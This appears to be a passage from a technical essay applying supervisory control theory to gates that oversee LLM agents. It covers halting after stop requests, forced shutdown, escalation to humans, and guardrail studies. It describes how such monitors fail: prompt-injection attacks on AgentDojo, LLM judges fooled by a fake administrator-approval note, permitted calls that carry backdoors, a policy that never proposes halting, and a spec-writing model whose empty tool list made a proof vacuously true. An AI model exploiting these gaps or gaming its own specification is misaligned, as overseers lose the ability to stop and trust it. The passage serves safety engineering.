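If the proof leaves out the policy, the guarantee depends entirely on the model of the tools and the environment. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) show that adding a single transition to the plant can break a guarantee. In their example, a machine passes parts to a buffer with room for only one, and a supervisor prevents overflow. The added transition lets the unloading command run while the part stays where it is. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and admits another part, so the buffer overflows. The bookkeeping agent would have the same problem if the bank reported *done* for a failed transfer, because the supervisor would allow *halt* even though the money was missing.

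The objection is correct, but the exchange is still worthwhile. A bank's payment service has a limited number of responses, which an engineer can look up, test and write down, but nobody can do this for the conditions under which a large trained model will propose a transfer. The table also remains valid when developers retrain or replace the policy, as long as the tools stay the same.

The plant model doesn't have to be exact either. Alshiekh and colleagues need only upper and lower limits on the flow of water. If the table contains uncontrollable events that never happen in reality, the real runs are still a subset of the runs for which the engineer computed the supervisor, so they stay out of B. Missing events are dangerous because a real run could then reach B. An engineer who is unsure whether the bank can lose a payment may therefore add an uncontrollable event from T to B. This makes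 the agent less useful, because the supervisor then has to refuse *begin* and the agent can no longer make payments.

Moon and Varshney argue that the match between specification and software does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the proof, but a more capable policy is more likely to find an event that the engineer left out.

The requirements can have gaps too. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, the language model that wrote the specification could see the program. The model left the list of tool calls permanently empty, because the workflow recorded its document reads under another name. The rule that every call on the list must be approved was then true only because the list had no entries. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all three of the project's quality checks, although nothing restricted which documents the agent read.

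Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, and their contracts caught about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential test of the recorded calls raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that no contract covered.

### What a permitted call can contain

The bookkeeping supervisor observes the same event, *begin*, whether the money goes to a supplier or to a thief. Gu and Zhu state this limit for their gate, which controls which actions occur, in what order and how often. A permitted action may still carry a software patch with a hidden backdoor, a recipient chosen by an attacker, or a secret in its arguments. A human may also approve something malicious, and the gate will then treat the approval as valid. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee. They add that if one of the agent's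 tools is a general command line, the guarantee is reduced to whatever holds for that tool, because a single permitted call can perform almost any action.

An engineer can bring some of this content into the model. The bookkeeping table could have one event for payments to approved suppliers and another for all other payments, and the supervisor could block the second. Gu and Zhu tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the approved file, so that the agent cannot use the approval for a different file. These methods work when an exact test exists, but whether an invoice is genuine or a progress report gives the operator a fair picture depends on what the text means.

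ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, show this limit. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models and blocked tool calls whose target came from untrusted data and was not part of the task. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in its reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

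A developer can add a second model to judge meaning, but such a judge makes mistakes. Ray tested eleven judges by adding a short note to their input that claimed prior approval from an administrator. For eight of them, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

When the gate relies on a fallible judge, its reliability depends on the learned policy. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one such gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it, because refusals had changed what the agent proposed next. An exact gate avoids this effect because the induction covers policies that adapt to refusals. A judge's error rate depends on which proposals it receives, so a rate measured without blocking may not hold once the gate starts blocking.

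## Does nonblocking mean that the agent will halt?

Nonblocking does not mean that the agent will halt. It guarantees that a path to a marked state always remains, but the agent may never take it. In W, the bookkeeping agent's supervisor permits *work*, *begin* and *halt*. If the learned policy proposes *work* every time, the supervisor permits it every time, the accounts stay correct and the agent never reaches H. This does not require a hostile policy, since an agent that always finds another invoice to enter behaves the same way.

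In the supervisor's closed loop, *halt* can follow any run that ends in W. This property is lost when this policy makes the proposals, because the only runs are then *work*, *work, work* and so on, and none of them continues to H.

### One path to H or all paths to H

Computation tree logic, a formal language for systems whose future can branch, can express the difference exactly. Its formulas combine A ("on every branch from here") or E ("on at least one branch") with G ("at every point of the branch") or F ("at some point of the branch").

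Ehlers and colleagues write nonblocking as AG EF *acc*, where *acc* is true in the marked states. For the bookkeeping agent this becomes AG EF H, which means that at every point of every run, at least one continuation reaches H. Certain halting is AF H, which means that every run reaches H at some point. An operator usually wants something in between, where the agent may work for any length of time but must reach H after any stop request.

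| Requirement | Formula | Bookkeeping agent under its supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never enters B | AG not B | Holds for every policy |
| A path to H always remains | AG EF H | Holds in the closed loop, but some policies break it |
| The agent reaches H | AF H | Fails if the policy always proposes *work* |
| The agent reaches H after any stop request | AG (stop → AF H) | Fails for the same reason |

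The maximally permissive supervisor does not change its behaviour when the stop request arrives. A path to H remains after another *work*, so nonblocking does not require the supervisor to disable *work*. The designer has to add a separate safety requirement that the agent may not start anything new after a stop request. A supervisor can enforce this by recording whether the request has arrived. After the request, the only permitted event in W is *halt*, and the only possible event in T is *done*, which leads to W. At most two more events can happen before the agent is in H.

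Even then, the agent may not halt. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule out options but cannot make things happen. If only one event remains possible, they write, "presumably this will happen". That assumption is reasonable for a machine with one thing left to do, but a learned policy can keep proposing *work*. The supervisor refuses each time, and the agent stays in W.

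An agent stuck in W with every new action refused is nearly as good as a halted one, since it has left no transaction open. The difference between being able to halt and actually halting matters more when a safe halt requires an action from the agent. If the bank did not complete transfers by itself, the agent would have to propose the second half, a controllable event *credit* from T to W. The plant would still be nonblocking, because *credit, halt* leads from T to H, so the supervisor would still permit *begin*. A policy that opened a transaction and never proposed *credit* would leave the money missing indefinitely, and the supervisor could not restore it by refusing the agent's other proposals.

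### Why the theory settles for the weaker property

Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisory control with reactive synthesis, a computer science method for constructing a controller directly from a logical formula. A typical formula requires that a grant eventually follows every request. The controller runs forever, chooses outputs at each step and must satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. Reactive synthesis can therefore handle requirements such as AF H, but in general it has no maximally permissive solution.

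Their example is a system that can move back and forth between two states, can go from either one to a goal, and must always reach the goal. One correct controller removes the step from the first state to the second, and another removes the step back. A controller that allowed every step either of them allows would let the system oscillate forever. A controller may also permit any finite number of switches between the two states before forbidding them, so for each such controller there is a more permissive one. As the number of permitted switches increases, the limit is a controller that forbids nothing, which is incorrect because the system might never reach the goal.

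The bookkeeping agent has the same problem. One supervisor could permit ten routine steps and then disable every event except *halt*, and another could permit eleven. There is no largest such limit, and a supervisor that permits every finite number of steps allows the agent to work forever.

AG EF H avoids this difficulty because combining two correct supervisors preserves each one's paths to H. Ehlers and colleagues prove that the maximally permissive controller for a formula of this form needs only the current state. They also give a polynomial-time translation from the basic supervisory control problem to a reactive synthesis problem with this formula. Their model does not specify which of the permitted events the plant will execute. For an agent behind a gate, that depends largely on the learned policy.

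Ware and Malik, in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* (2014), describe nonblocking as the condition that all components can "cooperatively complete their common tasks". They add that in a finite-state system, nonblocking is equivalent to termination under the fairness assumption that any event that is possible infinitely often eventually happens. In the bookkeeping agent, *halt* is possible each time the agent is in W, so fairness would require the policy to propose it at some point. The guarantee of halting then depends on an assumption about the policy, which is the only component that nobody has modeled.

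### When a random policy halts

Fairness is easier to assess using probability. Suppose the bank completes every transaction, and each proposal the policy makes in W counts as one turn. If the policy proposes *halt* with a fixed probability p > 0 at each turn, the agent is still running after n turns with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to zero, so the agent halts with probability one, after 1/p turns on average.

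If the agent has a p = 0.001 chance of halting on each turn, it runs for 1,000 turns on average. About 37% of runs last longer than that, and the share still running falls below 1% only after 4,603 turns. If a turn takes a minute, the average run lasts almost 17 hours. The agent is certain to halt eventually, but too slowly for an operator who has just pressed a stop button to consider it interruptible.

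If the probability changes from turn to turn, halting may not be certain at all. Suppose that the policy proposes *halt* at turn n with probability 1/(n+1)², which is 1/4 at the first turn, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The probability that the agent is still running after n turns is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(n+1)²) = (n+2) / (2(n+1)).

Each factor 1 − 1/(k+1)² equals k(k+2)/(k+1)², so almost everything in the product cancels, and the product tends to 1/2 as n grows. Half of all runs therefore never end, even though the policy has a positive chance of halting at every turn.

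Testing could easily miss this. About 45% of runs halt within the first ten turns and only another 5% halt later, but a tester who sees the early halts might expect the remaining runs to halt soon. An agent still running after 100 turns has a 99% chance of running forever.

If the probability of halting on each turn is below one, the agent halts with probability one exactly when these probabilities have an infinite sum. The sum of 1/(n+1)² is only about 0.64, so a policy with those probabilities may never halt. A policy with probabilities 1/(n+1) halts with probability one, because their sum is infinite. But it is still running after n turns with probability 1/(n+1), and its average number of turns is infinite.

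Gu and Zhu give conditions under which nonblocking does lead to termination. They assume that the policy is stationary, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state of the workflow and not on how the agent got there. After a refusal, it draws again from the same distribution. Their Assumption B adds three conditions for every state in which the run has not yet ended:

1. The policy proposes every permitted action with positive probability.
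2. When the environment moves, every possible uncontrollable event has positive probability.
3. The environment moves with positive probability if and only if some uncontrollable event is possible, and it leaves the policy some chance to act wherever the supervisor permits an action.

Under these conditions, the agent reaches a terminal state with probability one if and only if the closed loop is nonblocking. Suppose first that the closed loop is nonblocking and has m states. From each state, some path of at most m steps leads to a terminal state, and the agent follows that path with positive probability. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities. The chance that the agent is still running after k blocks of m steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to zero. If the closed loop is instead blocking, the agent has a positive chance of entering a state from which it cannot reach a terminal state.

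The policy that always proposes *work* violates the first condition because it gives *halt* probability zero. The policy with probabilities 1/(n+1)² satisfies that condition but is not stationary, because its probability of halting depends on how many turns have passed, even though the agent is in W at every turn.

Stationarity is a strong assumption for a language model, which reads a growing record of its actions and the refusals it has received. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may react to a refusal by changing what it proposes, repeating the same call or giving up. The first condition can fail too, because developers often configure language models to ignore unlikely continuations, and *halt* may be among them. Neither problem affects Gu and Zhu's safety result, which holds for every sequence of proposals. Their termination result holds only for policies that satisfy the assumptions,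 and it sets no upper limit on the time to halt, because q may be tiny.

### Why a better gate does not help

If a gate decides on each action before it takes effect, it cannot replace these assumptions about the policy and be both sound and transparent, however sophisticated it is. Ray calls a gate sound if the executed actions never violate the requirement, and transparent if it never interferes with a policy that would have complied anyway. By Ray's Theorem 1, such a gate can be both only if the requirement is a safety property. "The agent eventually halts" is not a safety property, because *halt* can still follow any finite number of routine steps.

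The proof is short for the bookkeeping agent. For every n, a policy that proposes *work* n times and then *halt* complies with the requirement, so a transparent gate must execute all n routine steps. Another policy proposes *work* forever. After any number of steps, its proposals so far are identical to those of a policy that is about to propose *halt*, so the gate must execute the next *work* too. The agent therefore never halts, and the gate is not sound.

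Ray extends the argument to gates that decide at random and to gates that may replace the proposed action with another. Both kinds can enforce only safety properties if they have to be transparent.

Ray's Proposition 1 contrasts such gates with an older theoretical device, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment by holding each payment until the policy proposes the confirmation. It could enforce halting in the same way, by holding back all the agent's work until the policy proposes *halt*. The bookkeeping agent could not operate like this, because it needs the result of each tool call to choose the next one.

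The theorem does not rule out enforcement if the designer gives up transparency or replaces "eventually" with a fixed limit. "At most 1,000 actions before halting" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking action 1,001. But Ray counts a run as safe if the gate blocks everything from some point on, so the theorem is satisfied even though the agent never reaches H. To ensure that the agent reaches H by a deadline, the supervisor must be able to force events as well as block them.

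### Marking more than the safe halt

Marked states in supervisory control usually stand for completed tasks, so an engineer may mark both the safe halt and the completion of the agent's work. Marking both changes what the supervisor permits, even though it looks harmless.

Suppose that the outside service in the bookkeeping example can finish the task. An uncontrollable event *answer* leads from L to a new state C, in which the accounts are complete. The service keeps its access to the accounts open and the agent cannot close it, so no event leads from C to H. If only H is marked, the deletion algorithm removes L and C as before, and the supervisor refuses *delegate*. If the designer also marks C, the algorithm keeps L because it has a path to a marked state. The supervisor now permits *delegate*, after which the agent can never reach the safe halt. The closed loop is still nonblocking, so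 a software tool that checks this property will report no error.

In logical terms, the designer wanted AG EF H but got the weaker AG EF (H or C). Multitasking supervisory control, developed by de Queiroz, Cury and Wonham, keeps such goals separate. As Ware and Malik describe it, the designer states several nonblocking requirements, and the supervisor must satisfy all of them at once.

In the example, one requirement would be a path to H and the other a path to C. The second should apply only until the agent halts, since no event leaves H. Ware and Malik mention another extension, generalised nonblocking, which can restrict a requirement to certain situations. Even then, no supervisor satisfies both requirements in this plant, because the only path to C goes through the service and no path leads from the service to H. The designer therefore learns before deployment that the agent needs a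 service it can cancel.

Gu and Zhu's terminal states include those in which the agent has completed the task, stopped without acting, or handed the task to a human. Their termination result therefore allows an agent to finish its task instead of stopping. They also require that no event lead out of the set of terminal states. This rules out marking W, because *begin* leads from W to T, but it still permits marking C. An engineer using their result for stop requests has to define the terminal states more narrowly.

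### Two supervisors that block each other

Even if H is the only marked state, two supervisors that are each nonblocking can make it unreachable together. Suppose that an auditor requires the agent to write a report before it halts. A security team separately requires that the agent write nothing after a stop request, in case somebody has hijacked it. Each team builds its own supervisor, and an event can occur only if both permit it. In W, with nothing pending, they permit the following:

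| Report written? | Stop requested? | Auditor's supervisor | Security team's supervisor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | *write* | *write*, *halt* | *write* |
| yes | no | *write*, *halt* | *write*, *halt* | *write*, *halt* |
| yes | yes | *write*, *halt* | *halt* | *halt* |
| no | yes | *write* | *halt* | neither |

The agent can always write the report and halt under the auditor's supervisor alone, and can always halt immediately under the security team's supervisor alone. When both supervisors are active and a stop request arrives before the agent has written the report, the agent can neither write the report nor halt.

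Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together if and only if the complete runs they permit are nonconflicting. The two supervisors here conflict, because a run that so far consists only of a stop request has no ending that both accept. Tests can miss this conflict, because a test will pass if it presses the button after the agent has written its report.

When the algorithm computes one supervisor for both rules, it deletes the state with a stop request and no report, because that state has no path to H. The stop request is uncontrollable and can arrive before the agent has done anything, so the algorithm then deletes the initial state too. No supervisor can satisfy both rules, so one of them has to change. The security team could exempt the final report from its ban, or trusted software outside the agent could write the report.

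### Paths that depend on other people

The nonblocking check can also miss the conflict. Suppose the operator can withdraw a stop request, and the engineer adds this to the plant as an uncontrollable event, *resume*. The blocked state now has a path to H through *resume, write, halt*. The two supervisors together pass the check, although an operator who wants the agent to halt from that state must first withdraw the stop request.

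Ware and Malik describe the same fault in a factory model. A machine makes two types of product, and the user sets a switch to choose which type the factory should deliver. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the machine make either type. If a robot is holding the wrong type, the supervisor delays delivery until the user changes the switch. The model is nonblocking because the user might change it at any time. In a second example, a computer plays a board game that the environment can reset. The supervisor may allow moves that commit the computer to losing, because a reset always offers another way to finish the game.

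Their remedy is to divide events into progressive and non-progressive ones. The system must now be able to get from every reachable state to a marked state through progressive events alone. Non-progressive events may still occur, and the supervisor must handle them, but completing a task cannot depend on them. An engineer can check an existing system by searching backwards from the marked states along progressive events and seeing whether the search finds every reachable state. This takes no more effort than the ordinary nonblocking check. A largest solution still exists, so the supervisor can still be maximally permissive.

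If the designer declares *resume* non-progressive, the conflict between the auditor and the security team reappears. The same method can show how much the bookkeeping agent relies on its learned policy. In the original table, only *halt* leads to H, and it occurs only if the policy proposes it. If the designer therefore declares *halt* non-progressive, no state except H has a path to H, and the algorithm deletes the initial state. A supervisor that can only refuse events cannot bring this agent to a safe halt unless the policy proposes *halt*.

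## Can a supervisor force the agent to stop or hand over?

If a supervisor can force *halt* itself, it no longer depends on the policy to propose it. This is a small change in software, because the gate already executes every tool call and can run its own halting routine. Suppose that, for the bookkeeping agent, this routine closes the banking session, releases the agent's lock on the accounts, withdraws its access keys and ends the process running the model.

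### Refusing, permitting and forcing

When the operator presses the stop button, the gate could refuse every later proposal, refuse everything except *halt*, or run *halt* itself.

| Response to the stop request | Agent in W | Agent in T |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every proposal | Stays in W | Moves to W after *done* and stays there |
| Permit only *halt*, and only in W | Reaches H if the policy proposes *halt* | Moves to W after *done*, then reaches H if the policy proposes *halt* |
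| Force *halt* at once | Reaches H | Ends in B |
| Force *halt* as soon as the agent is in W | Reaches H | Reaches H after *done* |

An agent that stays in W is inactive but has not halted. The accounts are in order, but the model is still running and producing proposals, which costs money. The banking session is open, the access keys still work, and nobody else can edit the accounts while the agent holds the lock. A gate that blocks every proposal also blocks a proposal to release the lock. If somebody restarts the gate with its normal settings, the agent resumes from the same point.

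Forcing *halt* ends all this. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) gives emergency shutdown as a reason for studying forced events. The forced halt is meant to take the system to a safe state immediately, "regardless of other pending activities". For the bookkeeping agent, however, an immediate halt leads to a safe state only if nothing is pending.

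### Forcible controllability

A supervisor can make a forcible event happen before all other events, including uncontrollable ones. Golaszewski and Ramadge extended the original theory to such events in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* (1987). According to Tong and Cai, the 1987 condition allowed at most one forced event at a time. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) gives a general version that lets the supervisor choose among forcible events.

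In their framework, an event can be forcible without being controllable. For example, air traffic controllers can make a plane land within 15 minutes, but they cannot keep it from landing eventually. The bookkeeping agent's *halt* is both forcible and controllable, since the gate can run it or block it.

Let P again be the set of strings the plant can produce and K a set of acceptable complete runs. K is forcibly controllable if at least one of these conditions holds for every string s in pre(K):

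- **Nothing needs forcing.** For every uncontrollable event u, if s followed by u is in P, it is also in pre(K).
- **Forcing works.** Some forcible event f keeps the run in pre(K), and no event that is not forcible does.

The last clause of the forcing condition excludes even harmless events because a forced event happens before any other. If the supervisor forces f after s, no ordinary event can follow s, so a specification that includes one there describes runs that will never occur.

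Reniers and Cai prove that for any nonempty K within the plant's marked runs, a supervisor can achieve exactly K without blocking if and only if K is forcibly controllable. Like Cai's version of the original theorem, theirs uses K to define which runs count as complete, so it does not need the condition pre(K) ∩ M = K. After s, their supervisor refuses events in the usual way unless an uncontrollable event could take the run out of pre(K), in which case it permits only the forcible events that keep the run in pre(K). By induction on length, the closed loop then produces exactly pre(K). Conversely, any supervisor that achieves K either forces an event after s, which gives the forcing condition, or leaves all uncontrollable events possible, in which case none of them can take the run out of pre(K).

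Unions of forcibly controllable sets are forcibly controllable, so a largest solution exists. Intersections may not be, which matters when two teams write rules separately. Suppose one team accepts only a forced halt as the response to an alarm, and another accepts only a forced handover to a human. The supervisor can enforce either rule alone before the uncontrollable harm occurs. When both rules apply, it has no permitted event to force, so the harm can happen.

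To compute the largest solution, Reniers and Cai change one step of the deletion algorithm. When an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted one, the algorithm now checks whether some forcible event leads from that state to a remaining state:

1. If there is none, it deletes the state as before.
2. If there is one, it keeps the state, records it as a forcing state and removes all events from it that are not forcible.
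3. If later deletions remove every state that the forcible events lead to, it deletes the forcing state as well.

The algorithm must keep a record of forcing states because it has removed the dangerous event from its working copy of the model. Without the record, it would treat a state that has lost its last forcible event as harmless. The worst-case time is still proportional to |Q|²|Σ|, the same as without forcing, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| is the number of events.

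One of their case studies is a small factory in which machine 1 puts parts into a buffer with room for one, and machine 2 takes them out. Either machine can break down while working, and if both are broken, machine 2 is repaired first. An ordinary supervisor has to prevent machine 1 from starting in some states because it could finish a part before the buffer has room. The forcing supervisor permits some of these starts, then forces machine 2 to start, or forces its repair if it has broken down, before machine 1 can finish. This allows the factory to do more, but its safety now depends on the forced event happening in time.

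The same power is less useful for the bookkeeping agent's unattended job. Suppose the gate can force a new event, *cancel*, which ends the job and leads from D back to W. The algorithm now keeps D as a forcing state, because *cancel* can pre-empt *crash*. But it also removes *finish*, which is not forcible. The supervisor therefore permits *detach* but cancels the job immediately afterwards, so no job ever finishes. It cannot safely wait to cancel, because in a model without time *crash* could be the next event.

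### Making the difference visible

The algorithm never forces *halt*, although it could. No uncontrollable event leads from W to a deleted state, so the supervisor has nothing to pre-empt there and only permits *halt*. Even if the designer requires that only *halt* may happen in W after a stop request, the set of possible strings is the same whether the gate permits *halt* or forces it. The theory compares these sets, and the agent's inactivity does not appear in any string.

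The engineer can model a period in which the gate executes nothing by adding an uncontrollable event, *idle*, from W to W. The specification then forbids *idle* in W after a stop request. A supervisor that can only refuse events cannot enforce this. Once the request has arrived, an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden state, so the ordinary algorithm deletes the post-request state. Because the request can arrive at any time, the deletions reach the initial state. If *halt* is forcible, the algorithm keeps the post-request state as a forcing state, and the problem has a solution.

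### Working backwards from the safe halt

An engineer can find the states where halting is inevitable by working backwards from H. The engineer adds a state to the set if the supervisor can force an event there that leads into the set, or if some event must happen there and every event the supervisor cannot prevent leads into the set.

| Round | Set | Reason for the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {H} | The agent has halted |
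| 1 | {H, W} | The gate can force *halt* in W |
| 2 | {H, W, T} | The supervisor refuses *halt* in T, so only *done* can happen, and it leads to W |
| 3 | {H, W, T} | No other state qualifies |

The supervisor cannot guarantee that the agent reaches H from D or L, because *crash* and *wait* can keep it from getting there. The supervisor already disables *detach* and *delegate*, so the agent can only be in W, T or H when a stop request arrives.

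The round in which a state joins limits how many events can still happen. After a stop request, this limit is at most two, whatever the policy proposes, because the gate refuses all its proposals from then on. The requirement AG (stop → AF H) failed when the supervisor could only refuse events. It now holds for every policy, provided that *done* must happen.

Computer scientists use the same construction for games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it, and they call the resulting set an attractor. A position where the first player moves belongs to the attractor if at least one move leads into the set, and a position where the opponent moves belongs if every move does. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) notes that the computation takes time linear in the number of moves, so it remains fast once the engineer has a list of all the states and transitions.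 In the bookkeeping example, the gate is the first player, with H as its target, and the bank is the opponent, although the bank has no interest in the outcome.

Brave and Heymann, in *On stabilization of discrete-event processes*, studied when a supervisor that can disable events but not force them can bring a process from any starting state into a chosen set of states and keep it there. Their approach suits a machine that keeps moving on its own, which a learned policy behind a gate may not do.

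Limiting the number of events does not solve this problem either. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) requires every path from an unmarked state to a marked one to take at most N events. In its example, a delivery vehicle can always reach a customer area but may keep driving back and forth between two storage zones. The supervisor removes such loops by refusing events. After a stop request, the bookkeeping agent satisfies this condition with N = 2 even if the gate merely permits *halt*. Refused proposals do not count as events, so a policy can make thousands of them without using either of its two allowed events.

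### A deadline for the bank

Two events can still take a very long time. If the bank can delay *done* indefinitely, the agent could still be in T any number of hours after the stop request. Forcing *halt* does not help, because it leads from T to B.

Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, add time to the theory with an event called *tick*, which marks one step of a global clock. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013) describe the model in *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*. Each ordinary event has a lower and an upper time bound, counted in ticks. An event with a finite upper bound is "prospective" and must happen by that bound unless another event intervenes. An event with an infinite upper bound is "remote" and may never happen. The supervisor can never disable *tick*, since no technology can stop the clock, but a forcible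 event can happen before the next tick. Forcing *halt* therefore means the agent halts before any more time passes. The *idle* event had the same role in the model without a clock.

Suppose that one tick is a minute and the bank always completes a transaction within five minutes. The state T then splits into six states according to how many minutes are left. With no minutes left, *tick* cannot happen, so *done* must happen, and this state belongs to the set of states from which halting is inevitable. With one minute left, either *done* leads to W or *tick* leads to the state with no minutes left, so this state belongs to the set too. The same reasoning covers the other four. The agent therefore reaches H at most five minutes after any stop request.

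If *done* is remote, *tick* can always follow *tick* in T. The backward computation then ends at {H, W}, and the supervisor would have to disable *begin* to guarantee a halt after every stop request.

A requirement with a fixed deadline can also have a maximally permissive supervisor, whereas "the agent eventually halts" has none. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one exists for requirements of the form "reach a marked state within N ticks", as long as any supervisor can meet them. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle must reach a customer area within 10 minutes and its charging area within 18. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor fails because it lets the vehicle stay in a storage zone for any number of ticks.

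The five-minute limit is an assumption about the bank, which the engineer has to justify with a contract or a long record of transactions. The proof does not cover a transaction that takes longer. Adding a timeout to the gate does not remove the need for this evidence, because the supervisor can then detect that five minutes have passed but still cannot determine where the money is. An engineer who models the timeout as an event from T to W is assuming that the transaction is no longer open.

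A forcible *rollback* from T to W would be better. It cancels the transaction and returns the money to the first account. T then joins the set because the gate can force *rollback*, and the guarantee no longer depends on when the bank answers. At most two events still follow a stop request, but they are now *rollback* and *halt*. The gate could also give the bank a few minutes to finish and force *rollback* only if it doesn't, which would save many transactions that were about to succeed.

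For this to work, *rollback* has to be a single event that the gate can complete by itself. If the gate has to send the bank a cancellation request and wait for confirmation, it can force the request but not the cancellation. The confirmation is another uncontrollable event, which needs its own deadline. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be rolled back.

Time bounds also make *cancel* useful for the unattended job. Suppose the job cannot crash in its first ten minutes. The supervisor can permit *detach*, let the job run and force *cancel* before the tenth minute ends. Short jobs now have time to finish, and halting becomes inevitable from D. Reniers and Cai distinguish strong forcing, which pre-empts every other event, from weak forcing, which pre-empts only the passage of time. If forcing is weak, the supervisor needs the ten minutes without crashes, because once a crash is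 possible, *crash* may come before *cancel* within the same minute.

### Handing over to a human

Escalation has a different end state, E, in which the agent has asked a human a question and is waiting for the answer. The gate can force the event *ask*, which takes the agent from W to E. The human can then answer *approve*, which leads back to W, or *reject*, which leads to H. Working backwards from E gives {E}, then {E, W}, then {E, W, T} if *done* has a deadline. The supervisor can therefore guarantee that the agent hands over the decision from these states.

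The supervisor cannot guarantee that the human will answer. The human may be asleep, busy or unsure, so *approve* and *reject* are remote events, and the model allows *tick* to repeat forever in the escalation state E. Escalation is therefore safe only if no uncontrollable event can lead from E to a bad state, however many ticks pass.

This restricts what the agent may hold while it waits. Asking in the middle of a transaction would leave the money missing until somebody answered, so the supervisor has to let the bank finish or force *rollback* before it forces *ask*. The agent should also release its lock on the accounts, or one unanswered question could keep the whole department from working. Others may then change the accounts, so an approval that would have been sensible when the agent asked may be wrong by the time it arrives. After *approve*, the agent therefore has to return to W and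 check the accounts again instead of carrying out the payment it had prepared.

Waiting is sometimes safe only for a while. If an invoice is due on Friday and the agent's question is still unanswered on Saturday, the payment is late. The engineer can model the late payment as an event with a lower time bound and let the supervisor force an exit from E before that event becomes possible. The engineer must also choose which exit to force by default. Treating silence as approval would let the agent obtain any permission by asking when nobody is there. Forcing *halt* leaves the invoice unpaid but gives the agent no permission that a human did not grant. A forcible *halt* from E also lets the operator stop an agent that is still waiting for an answer.

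The agent also waits harmlessly in state L, but nobody can end that wait, whereas the gate can always force *halt* in E. A designer who wants a safe halt therefore has to check that a forced exit exists, and cannot treat the handover as the end of the run the way Gu and Zhu do.

### When waiting is dangerous

Some systems have no safe waiting state. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next action does not stop the car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail should replace a dangerous action with a better one. They built such a guardrail, ReGuard, by further training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in simulators.

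ReGuard is based on a measure of how close the system will come to failure. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of safety in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, with negative values for failure. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over times t of ℓ(sₜ)).

The inner minimum is the worst moment of a run, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that moment is least bad. If V(z) is negative, no policy can avoid failure from z. The guardrail estimates the corresponding value for each proposed action. It allows the action if the estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action it rates safest. With an exact value and a correct model, this would keep the car out of every situation where a crash is unavoidable, much as the deletion algorithm keeps the bookkeeping agent out of D.

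In the main experiment, a model reads a text description of a road with obstacles and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each model made all the driving decisions. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task and are much less capable than current ones.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guardrail that sees the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
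| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect other models, intervening only when it predicted danger. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a filter for unsafe output that they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, as if a car could stop instantly. LlamaGuard did not help more cars reach the goal. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because LlamaGuard looked only one action ahead and often detected danger when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together and had the highest success rate with every model. A forced event can also come too late, because it is useful only while the system is in a state from which forcing works.

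In a shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, so this small test is weak evidence for the method.

A third task resembles escalation, because the guardrail could advise a driver, played by another language model, but could not make it act on the advice. Advice at dangerous moments raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of drives still failed, even though the researchers supplied the right manoeuvre and the guardrail only had to phrase the advice.

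These results are evidence that learned recovery can reduce accidents, but they do not prove that it prevents them, because ReGuard only approximates V from simulated experience. ReGuard recognised as unsafe only 56% of the driving actions after which its own recovery failed, and Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. The guardrail that saw the true positions also came from reinforcement learning, so its failures do not show how many crashes were unavoidable. A different agent may also lead ReGuard into situations that were rare in training. The method also needs a simulator that predicts harm reliably, which many areas of agent work lack.

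The backward computation for the bookkeeping agent covers every policy because it checks every state in a small model. ReGuard can handle situations that nobody has listed, but its success rates apply to the situations the researchers tested. An engineer can combine the two by letting a learned component choose only among actions that the supervisor has already found safe. After a stop request in T, for example, the learned component could decide whether to wait for the bank or roll the transaction back at once, and the gate would force *rollback* if the wait exceeded five minutes. A poor choice would waste time or cancel a transaction that was about to succeed, but the agent would still reach H.

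## What if an action cannot be stopped once it has started?

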